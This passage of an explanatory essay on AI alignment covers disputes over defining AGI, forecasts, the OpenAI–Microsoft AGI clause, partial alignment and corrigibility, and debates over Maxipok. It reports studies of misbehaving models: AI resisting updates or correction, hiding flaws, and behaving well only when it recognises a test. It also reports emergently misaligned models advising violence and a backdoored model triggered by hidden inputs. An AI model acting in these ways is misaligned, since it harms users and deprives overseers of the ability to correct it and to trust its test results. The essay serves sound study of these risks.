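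A single scale therefore works well for comparing generations of AI, but poorly for choosing between this year's leading models or deciding whether one of them has a particular dangerous skill. The index also rises through the range where people have disagreed about whether AGI is present, with no natural place to draw a line.

### Drexler's specialised services

In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI might never be one general system. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* described "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Some would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any one system having broad aims of its own. Recursive improvement would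 happen across a research industry that was automating itself piece by piece.

Under the proposal, no individual system would cross the line between narrow and general AI, because only the collection of services would be general. The proposal also offered a safety strategy in which people could give each service limited information and a limited job, and use some services to check others.

Drexler's forecast about engineering has held up poorly. Developers found that training one model on a huge variety of text gave it many skills at once, and GPT-6 Astra alone handles software, cybersecurity, science and office work. This can be cheaper than building a separate system for each task. If, for example, a specialised system cost $10 million to build, 1,000 of them would cost $10 billion. A general model that cost $5 billion, plus $1 million to adapt it to each task, would do the same work for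 $6 billion. With only 100 tasks, the specialised systems would be cheaper, at $1 billion against $5.1 billion. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, remain where the task is valuable enough to justify a system of its own.

Drexler's account of how people would organise AI has held up better. Companies often give a general model a bounded task, a few tools and a second model to check the result, and AI research is being automated task by task, much as he described. But the limits now come from the instructions and permissions around the model, not from its abilities. A general model doing translation might write an exploit if someone removed its restrictions, which a translation program from 2019 could not have done. The safety benefit of his scheme therefore depends on whether those restrictions hold.

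### Whether AGI should be the goal

If people can't agree on what AGI is, researchers might do better to stop aiming at it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes that case by describing six traps. A shared word gives a false impression of agreement. Vague goals make experiments hard to refute. Researchers present choices about which abilities matter as purely technical, although those choices depend on values. Money and luck can determine which goals researchers pursue. Developers who promise a general tool can put off saying what it is for. And the people it will affect, like experts from other fields, have little say.

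Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue many specific goals at once and involve more people in choosing them. They consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would be enough, and they credit Morris and colleagues with openly examining disagreements about the term. They reply that people usually want AGI to serve as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the term's cultural associations would encourage hype however carefully researchers defined it. If the field insists on a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

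That substitute is at least as open to dispute as AGI. The paper's argument about specific goals is stronger, and it also applies to safety. A laboratory can work out what to test from a goal like "prevent a model from helping someone make a pathogen", but not from "prepare for AGI".

A shared name for the goal can still guide planning. Morris and colleagues note that the concept connects researchers' goals with predictions and risks, and that leading companies have written such goals into their mission statements. A government may need a word for what those companies are trying to build even if it doesn't approve of the aim. The name also helps people notice that progress in coding, mathematics and office work may come from the same models, which a list of separate goals could obscure. Even Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a unifying goal may be crucial where people must act together,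 such as on climate change. Avoiding an AI catastrophe may be another case.

The two positions are compatible if people use the term "general intelligence" to describe broadly where AI development is heading, and base decisions on specific abilities. The term is most harmful when someone asks for the date when AI will reach general intelligence.

### One word, several dates

Three recent forecasts appear to differ by more than twenty years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the researchers behind the 2023 levels, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a broader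 milestone and got much later answers, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI: roughly, AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Probably before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Institute's panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster), assuming it comes this century |

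Hassabis's standard includes the rarest human achievements. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. A system could qualify as Legg's minimal AGI and still fail this test.

The word "every" may account for many of the panel's extra years. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and the dates when AI overtakes top professionals in them follow a normal distribution centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of five years. AI would lead in half the occupations by 2032, but on average it would not lead in the last one until about 2.5 standard deviations later, in 2044. Two forecasters with the same expectations could therefore give dates 12 years apart if one was asked about most occupations and the other about every occupation.

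Forecasters disagree even when their definitions are similar. The AI Futures Project thinks AI that can automate all white-collar work, a milestone much like the panel's, could well arrive before 2028. They may disagree partly because the panel answered in April and May 2026, before Astra and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. A planner who saw only three dates for "AGI" could not tell which differences came from definitions and which from beliefs about the world. To separate them, forecasters would have to give dates for the same list of abilities.

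### AGI as a contractual event

OpenAI and Microsoft had to settle the definition of AGI because large payments depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined the term, but not precisely enough to resolve a dispute.

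The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI by profit instead. OpenAI would have achieved it only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is a very poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions, and a truly general AI might earn little if rivals sold something equally good. The definition made more sense as a contract term, because it protected Microsoft's rights until the technology could repay the investors.

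In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI so that an independent panel of experts would verify OpenAI's declaration. OpenAI announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel did so, and Microsoft's exclusive rights also lasted until AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. If the payments had been a hypothetical $5 billion a year, a verdict in 2029 instead of 2027 would have cost OpenAI another $10 billion. The panel would have had to choose one date from a period in which AI systems had some superhuman abilities and lacked others.

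On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft. The payments now run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone, and Willison reached the same conclusion. The companies now rely on fixed dates and a payment cap, which they can check without agreeing on what general intelligence is.

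## Is a partly aligned system partly safe?

No current AI system is fully aligned, so anyone who deploys one has to judge whether it is aligned well enough. If systems become safer as they become more aligned, each improvement in a system's behaviour makes disaster less likely. If they don't, a system that does well on every test could still be about as dangerous as one that does badly.

### Four kinds of partial alignment

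People use "partly aligned" for at least four different things. Suppose an AI manages a pension fund.

- It may have the right aims but make errors. It tries to do what the pensioners want and sometimes misreads a company's accounts.
- It may behave properly in most situations. It follows the rules in ordinary markets and hides its losses in a crash.
- It may have some of the right values. It earns high returns within the law, but gives no weight to whether pensioners can withdraw their money when they need it.
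- It may be loyal to some people and not others. It serves the fund's managers at the pensioners' expense.

All four are consistent with a record of 99% good decisions, but they lead to different results as the system becomes more capable. An AI whose only flaw is making errors will probably make fewer, while one that ignores withdrawals will get better at locking money away in profitable investments.

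Divided loyalty is the easiest of the four to express as a number. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures misalignment as the chance that two randomly chosen agents, human or AI, have conflicting goals on a subject, weighted by how important the subject is to each. One example involves a customer, a shop and the shop's recommendation system. Their goals for groceries are compatible, and the score is 0.09. The score for household goods is 0.42, because the customer wants to avoid impulse buying while the system's goal is to raise the value of each order. The overall score is the average, 0.26.

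That average does not show that the "partly aligned" system is mostly aligned with the shop that owns it. By the same figures, the weighted conflict over household goods is only 0.25 between the system and the shop, but 0.70 between the system and the customer.

The measure is less suitable for catastrophic risk because, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, it counts every agent equally regardless of power. The score is about 0.5 when 1,000 people divide evenly over where to build a library, but only 0.002 when 999 people share a goal and one AI has the opposite goal, even if the AI controls the electricity grid.

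### What a 1% error rate costs

Suppose a system acts properly 99% of the time and takes 1,000 important actions. If people can undo its errors, they will have about ten to repair. If any error is fatal, the system's chance of getting all 1,000 actions right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. To have a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal error, it would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

As with Yudkowsky's two dozen changes, the result assumes that the errors are independent. If 99 of every 100 systems trained in a certain way always act properly and the other one always acts badly, a system chosen at random has a 99% chance of acting properly every time, whether it takes one action or 1,000.

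Few errors are fatal in practice. If only one in 1,000 is irreparable, the chance of avoiding an irreparable error is about 99%, even when errors are independent. The error rate is therefore a poor measure of safety unless people also know how many of the errors they could undo and whether errors tend to cluster.

### What happens when a value is missing

The best-known argument that degrees of alignment don't help is in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which claims that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery but not real discoveries, and spend eternity having that feeling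 without discovering anything.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect an intelligent mind to acquire boredom by itself, because most goal-seeking systems would explore only enough to find a good option and then repeat it. He also says that only some omissions from a system's values would destroy all value.

*On the fragility of values* replies that values are fragile while people are defining them, but "reasonably robust" once fully specified. To see why, let *U* be a complete measure of what people value, and let *W* be a mistaken extra aim that can never add more than one unit. An AI that maximises *U* + *W* will choose a world at most one unit worse, by *U*, than the best possible world. If it were any worse, the best world would have a higher total. A small extra preference can therefore do little harm, whereas a missing value might ruin everything. A commenter adds that a missing value may still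 be produced as a by-product, as the modern economy produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without anyone aiming to.

The proof depends on the cap on *W*. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a step towards a goal, even slightly, can cause severe misalignment. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a task, then needs 1,000 moves before it can finish another, an average of 0.1 points per move. Suppose the designer also awards one point for every move spent at the last stage before the finish. This mistaken reward is only 1% of the real one, but the agent can collect it without limit, so it earns ten times as many points by staying at that stage forever as by finishing tasks.

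### The theorem on omitted goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model people who care about several attributes of the world but give an AI an objective that includes only some of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the AI pursues this objective as far as possible, people's well-being eventually falls below any given level.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each of the four has a numerical level, and the total value is their sum. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the levels start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the designers tell the system to raise only revenue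 and engagement. The total can rise at first, reaching 20 when all four levels are 5. If the system continues, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- People care about everything the objective omits. Otherwise they would lose nothing when it disappeared.
- The attributes compete for something limited. If the system could raise revenue without using attention that diversity needs, it would have no reason to reduce diversity.
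- Extreme trade-offs are bad. If a unit of revenue always made up for a lost unit of diversity, the system could go on exchanging them without harm. Formally, the possible worlds above any given level of value must form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one omitted attribute has a long way to fall. In the example, diversity and well-being stop at zero, which limits the damage.
- The system pursues the same objective to the end. If it had stopped at 20, everyone would have been better off.

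The first two assumptions are plausible for most things people value. The third usually holds, because people care less about each additional unit of something they already have plenty of. The fourth depends on the stakes, and it clearly holds when the omitted attribute is human survival. Designers have more control over the fifth than over the others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the system to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown. The second is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals. At the start of the example, a small increase in revenue uses half as much attention as the same increase in diversity, so designers should begin with revenue and engagement.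 Once all four attributes reach 5, no further trade is worthwhile and the designers should stop.

Revising a system's objective works only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from making the revision. If it might waste any amount of resources, only switching it off at once guarantees avoiding a loss.

The theorem is therefore a strong argument against giving a powerful system an incomplete objective and leaving it alone, but a weaker one against today's practice, in which companies retrain their models every few months. The theorem will matter more as systems act for longer between reviews.

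Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that alignment doesn't have to be perfect and that an expert designer could in principle build in some tolerance for error. But they deny that a "mostly aligned" AI would bring mostly good outcomes. They argue that an AI could be nice 95% of the time for many reasons, and that those reasons need not lead to any kind of good outcome.

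The argument that a 95% aligned system may still be unsafe is convincing for systems that behave well only in some situations, because the remaining 5% may include the one critical attempt. It is less convincing for systems that have the right aims but make errors, since those errors are not especially likely to occur when they would do the most damage. A score of 95% doesn't show which kind of system a developer has.

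### Systems that help to correct themselves

A corrigible system lets people correct it, including by changing its aims or turning it off. Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility* uses the word more broadly, for a system that also keeps its developers informed and helps them find out whether they built the right thing. He argues that such a system can start out flawed, because it will help remove its own flaws.

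An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in its values tends to persist or grow. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that many different starting points lead to it, so developers would need only to get close enough.

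The first step also seems achievable to him. A system doesn't need an accurate model of human values to predict that people want its off button to work, or that they don't want it to lie. He expects these predictions to improve as systems become more intelligent.

The argument depends on the system helping to remove its flaws, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the first generation of a system has 20 flaws. In each generation, the developers and the system together remove half of the flaws, and the next round of training adds two. The number of flaws falls from 20 to 12, 8, 6 and 5, and eventually settles at 4. It also settles at 4 if the first generation has 50 flaws or 10. If the system instead hides its flaws and none are removed, the number grows by two each generation.

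Corrigibility might fail to have this effect for several reasons. Christiano himself argues that if a system accepts correction only as a means to its own long-term aims, a slight difference between those aims and the overseer's would make them adversaries. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a similar point about training.

*Corrigibility Transformation* explains that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further updates, so a partly aligned system may resist the training that would finish aligning it. The paper proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into one that leads the AI to accept updates. The AI judges its actions by the reward it would expect if it could refuse an update without penalty, so it gains nothing by resisting.

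The argument could also fail if developers run out of visible flaws to fix. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares them to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks and drag, but once these are fixed, the ship passes every test and further testing gives no information about storms. Shipbuilders can use a theory of waves and materials to predict how the ship will perform in a storm, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system will change after it has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Training against each bad behaviour may also hide the underlying fault without fixing it.

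If tests cannot detect one in four new flaws, the detectable flaws in the earlier calculation settle at three, but the undetectable ones increase by one every two generations. After ten generations there are five undetectable flaws, even though the test results are as good as they will get.

The essay concludes that this path is "near guaranteed to fail", but its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The estimate is based on imagined faults that would pass every test, and the essay acknowledges that someone looking for such faults may overestimate the risk. It also acknowledges that each fault developers catch improves the odds somewhat.

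Harms made a version of Christiano's argument in *0. CAST*, where he proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. He doubts that corrigibility would emerge automatically, as Christiano hoped, in systems trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences. Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility can't protect against failures of the learning itself. The argument therefore gives a good reason to prefer a system that accepts correction to one that is merely well behaved, but we still need to know whether a system really does accept it.

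### One bundle or many traits

A developer can list bad behaviours and fix them one at a time if they are separate traits, but if they share a cause, training that affects one may change all of them. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a shared cause.

Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer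 GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. A model trained on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, also became misaligned, though mostly when the questions resembled its training data.

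Betley and colleagues review several later studies that looked for the cause inside the models. One found that training on insecure code strengthened an internal feature, which the researchers called a "toxic persona", and that unrelated questions then activated it. Others reduced the misalignment by suppressing a similar internal pattern. A small amount of further training on good examples, even from a different field, also noticeably reduced misalignment. This somewhat supports Christiano's hope that a correction in one place will help elsewhere.

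*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that the average score across traits such as "evil", "harmful" and "dishonest" rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after narrow training, and that every trait it lists rose sharply. These averages are compatible with the traits forming a single bundle, but don't prove that they do. Suppose six bad traits each appear in half of a model's answers. All six appear together in half of the answers if they form one bundle, but in only one answer in 64 if they are independent, and the averages are the same in both cases.

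Other results show that a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests is at least partly separate from its tendency to volunteer terrible advice. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to accept harmful requests did so without developing the wider misalignment.

If traits are partly separate, a model can improve in one respect and worsen in another. Suppose an update lowers a model's rate of improper actions from 4% to 2% but raises its rate of failing to report blocked tasks from 2% to 4%. The average of the two rates stays at 3%, so a single alignment score based on that average would not change.

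Some traits seem to share causes and others don't. A developer who trains a model for a narrow purpose should test it for unrelated harms, because the training may have caused those too. But a good result on one kind of misbehaviour is only weak evidence about the rest.

### Random errors and consistent ones

A system that pursues the wrong aim should fail in a consistent direction, while one that is merely unreliable should fail in different ways each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard statistical formula to separate the two:

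error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

The researchers ran several models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Harder questions explain some of this, but even on the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

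In the Qwen3 family of models, larger versions failed more consistently on easy questions but more randomly on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it. The researchers conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

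Repetition can correct random errors. In the example of 1,000 actions that must all be right, a system with a 1% chance of error on each has about a 0.004% chance of success. If it makes each decision three times independently and follows the majority, its chance rises to 74%, and with five attempts it rises to 99%. Voting doesn't correct a consistent error, since all five attempts will agree on the wrong action. The vote also has to happen before the system acts, because an agent in the real world usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

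The study is better evidence about unreliable systems than about systems with wrong aims. Its tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues say they don't think the training objectives were meaningfully wrong. When an objective is wrong, they expect consistent error to dominate as models become more capable. The theorem on omitted goals concerns that case, so the two results don't conflict. The models the study tested are also more than a year old.

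Emergent misalignment falls somewhere between pursuing a goal and making random errors. Betley and colleagues describe it as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", but the answers are harmful far more often than random errors would be.

### What a test score can say about hidden aims

A failure rate measured in tests is good evidence about situations like the ones tested. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate in such situations is probably below 0.1%, but the tests put no limit on its failure rate in other situations.

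*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model trained to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The model showed misalignment only when the trigger was present, so anyone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong. If a trigger appears in one request in a million, 10,000 ordinary tests have about a 1% chance of including it, but a service that handles a billion requests will receive it about 1,000 times.

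The form of a question can affect a model's behavior as much as a trigger can. Betley and colleagues found that models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to format them as computer code, and that some models that had seemed unaffected also did so. Any single misalignment rate therefore depends partly on the test used to measure it.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has hidden hostile aims, and that a model without them would always pass. If a hostile model would fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. But if it would recognise the test and behave well, the chance stays at 10% however many times the developer repeats the test.

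Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. A model that behaves well only because it is being tested would tend to avoid visible failures, so any failure that appears is probably not faked.

Evidence from inside a model could help because it doesn't depend on the model misbehaving during a test. Finding the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment is a first step, but so far researchers have found them in models they had deliberately made misaligned, where they already knew what to look for.

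## Are possible futures either very good or nearly worthless?

How much humanity would lose from a partly aligned AI depends on whether a future can be partly good. If every possible future is either very good or nearly worthless, planners only need to make the very good ones more likely. But if many futures fall in between, someone who only tries to avoid disaster may miss large improvements, and may sometimes make the future worse.

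Bostrom's Maxipok rule fits the view that possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Under this rule, people who want to do the most good for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom argued that the future could be so valuable that even a small reduction in the risk of losing it should outweigh most other benefits.

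Beckstead (2013) replied in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that this reasoning shows how much the long-term future matters, but not that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it. Some choices have very long-lasting effects without saving or ending civilisation. The framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and theirs has been hard to change ever since. Extinction would be far worse than a flawed constitution, but improving a constitution might be much easier than preventing extinction.

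Bostrom replied by e-mail, and Beckstead published the reply below his own essay. Bostrom pointed out that a civilisation permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" already counts as an existential catastrophe, so his rule covers more than extinction. He accepted that the concept is more useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful if many plausible futures vary continuously in value. He mentioned, in favour of two categories, the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course.

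### Splitting the value of an action

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) turn Bostrom's remark into an explicit thesis they call Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, possible futures cluster at very high value or near zero, with few in between, and nothing people do can move a future outside those clusters. Value here means the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the universe.

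They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the person wastes the time or money instead. The gain in expected value from *x* is

(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

Px and Pb are the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe with and without the action. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future with and without the action, if no catastrophe happens. A catastrophe is assigned a value of zero. The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Under Maxipok, only the first term counts.

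In the main example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Theเอ probability of survival is therefore 0.99 without a world government (Pb) and 1 with one (Px). If the surviving future is worth 1 without a world government (Kb), it is worth 0.95 with one (Kx).

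existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The total is −0.04, so forming the government is the worse option, but anyone who followed Maxipok would form it.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the 5% loss has to last. If it had only a one-in-five chance of lasting and would otherwise soon fade, the expected loss would be 1%, and the two options would be equally good. Second, the 1% risk has to end with the century. If it returned every century and only a world government could remove it, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 5% during the sixth century, and the government would be the better choice.

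MacAskill and Assadi say that Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can meaningfully change the chance of catastrophe and if differences within each cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. The second condition needs to be stricter than it sounds. Futures worth 0.95 and 1 are close together compared with their distance from zero, yet in the example the difference between them outweighs a 1% risk of extinction. Maxipok is reliable only if differences within the upper cluster are small compared with the changes in risk that people can bring about, which may be a fraction of a percentage point.

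### Why futures might fall into two groups

One defence of Dichotomy, developed from a suggestion by Bostrom, is that perhaps any civilisation that achieves 1% of what is possible will go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this because an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind.

A more careful version starts from wealth. People benefit less from each extra unit they spend on themselves, while the satisfaction they get from each extra unit spent on doing good may fall much more slowly. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 100 × ln(*x*) + 0.01 × *y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on doing good. Once they have spent 10,000 units on themselves, they get more satisfaction from spending the rest on doing good. Someone with 20,000 units would spend half on doing good,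 and someone with a million would spend 99%. A very rich civilisation could therefore spend most of its resources on doing good even if its people had only a weak wish to do so.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that people could also keep spending more and more wealth on some selfish desires, such as living as long as possible or being richer than everyone else. Those who do spend their wealth on moral aims may be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, keep building temples to their god.

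Dichotomy could also hold if value has an upper limit that is easy to approach. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a hundred billion happy, free people with an unspoilt Earth. It seems wrong to gamble that society on a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, so perhaps it already has a large share of the value any future could have. If so, most futures that avoid disaster might be close to the limit.

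This works only if the limit is low enough that most surviving futures approach it, but high enough that the present world hasn't already done so. A limit can also make the value of humanity's future depend on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere in the universe. Suppose total value is *W* ÷ (*W* + 10), where *W* is all the wellbeing in the universe. If nobody else exists, doubling the wellbeing in humanity's future from 30 units to 60 makes that future only 14% more valuable. If aliens already have 1,000 units, the same doubling increases the value humanity adds by 94%, close to the 100% increase there would be without a limit.

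MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people who believe in a limit may have to act much like people who don't. But their conclusion depends on the curve. With 1 − e^(−*W*/10), which approaches its limit faster, the doubling adds about 5% no matter how many aliens there are.

Suffering is a more serious problem for this defence. Making a future of extreme suffering ten times larger would plausibly make it ten times as bad, so badness may have no limit even if goodness does. Bad futures would then spread over an enormous range instead of clustering near zero. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system is already near the upper limit of value, even a one-in-10²² chance of filling all of them with suffering could make survival bad on average. Someone who accepted this might favour extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

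The third defence, which MacAskill and Assadi call Extremity of the Best, is that the best use of resources is far better than nearly all other likely uses. In their precise version, the best uses produce on average more than a thousand times as much value per unit of resources as other positive uses. If so, a civilisation that missed the best use would be worth almost nothing by comparison. Yudkowsky's claim that one missing human value could ruin the future has a similar implication.

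It is weak support for this defence that nearly all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless. Very few possible arrangements are working cars, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. The answer depends on how future people are likely to use resources, and there is little evidence about that. In one survey, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests that a few experiences may be far better than the rest. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure does too.

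MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best experience possible, followed by neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so preferring the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have known. MacAskill and Assadi think the first option is either better or not clearly worse, though people may lack the imagination to judge. They remain agnostic about Extremity of the Best.

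### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest, the future could have an intermediate value, because different groups may control different parts of the universe. Suppose groups that use their resources in the best way control a share *s* of all resources, and everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per unit. The future is then worth *s* + (1 − *s*)/1,000 of the maximum, which is about 30% if *s* is 30% and about 60% if *s* is 60%. When *s* is 30% and catastrophe is unlikely, raising *s* by one percentage point is worth about as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points. The initial division of space could last indefinitely, because the distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to capture.

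*Beyond Maxipok*, an earlier essay by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, assigns little probability to divided futures because groups could trade. A group that cares only about its home region, for example, might let another group use distant stars in exchange for help at home.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, objected that dividing resources among vast numbers of groups would make most futures similar. If 10,000 equal groups each have an independent 30% chance of using their resources well, the share used well will nearly always be within about one percentage point of 30%, so surviving futures would cluster there. This does not justify Maxipok, though, because an action that raised every group's chance to 40% would move the whole cluster to about 40%.

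The other general objection is uncertainty. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit, or how much better the best uses of resources are. Suppose a planner is 80% sure of Dichotomy and can fund one of two projects. One cuts existential risk and gains 0.01 whether or not Dichotomy is true. The other improves the future given survival, and gains 0.05 if Dichotomy is false but nothing if it is true. Both have an expected gain of 0.01, so a 20% doubt about Dichotomy is enough to make them equally valuable.

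MacAskill and Assadi concede that this reasoning is too quick if more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. If the risk project gained ten times as much in that case, its expected gain would be 0.082, about eight times that of the other project. Philosophers have no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories, and under some methods Extremity of the Best raises the stakes.

MacAskill and Assadi answer that a planner who gives extra weight to a view on which the best use is a thousand times better must also consider views on which it is 100,000 or ten billion times better, with no natural stopping point. Unless those views become unlikely as fast as their stakes grow, the expected value is infinite or undefined. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison, but it doesn't show how to make a better comparison.

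Maxipok might still be right if only catastrophes had lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument would support preventing the end of civilisation, not existential catastrophe in general. AI alignment would then lose its priority, because an AI that killed everyone could continue a civilisation of its own. They also expect things other than catastrophes to have lasting effects. AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since digital agents can copy themselves exactly and reload older versions to check whether their goals have drifted. They think civilisation is at least as likely to enter some nearly inescapable state this century as to go extinct.

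### A weaker Dichotomy

These objections work best against the strict thesis. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, his collected forum posts, Cotton-Barratt argues that Maxipok is a heuristic, so people should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules, and a few exceptions don't refute it. He doubts that Bostrom would have accepted the strict version of Dichotomy. He finds it more plausible that *most* lasting mistakes would leave a future less than 10% as good as it could have been. On this weaker version, such mistakes would themselves be existential catastrophes, and a world government that reduced the future's value by only 5% would be an unusual case.

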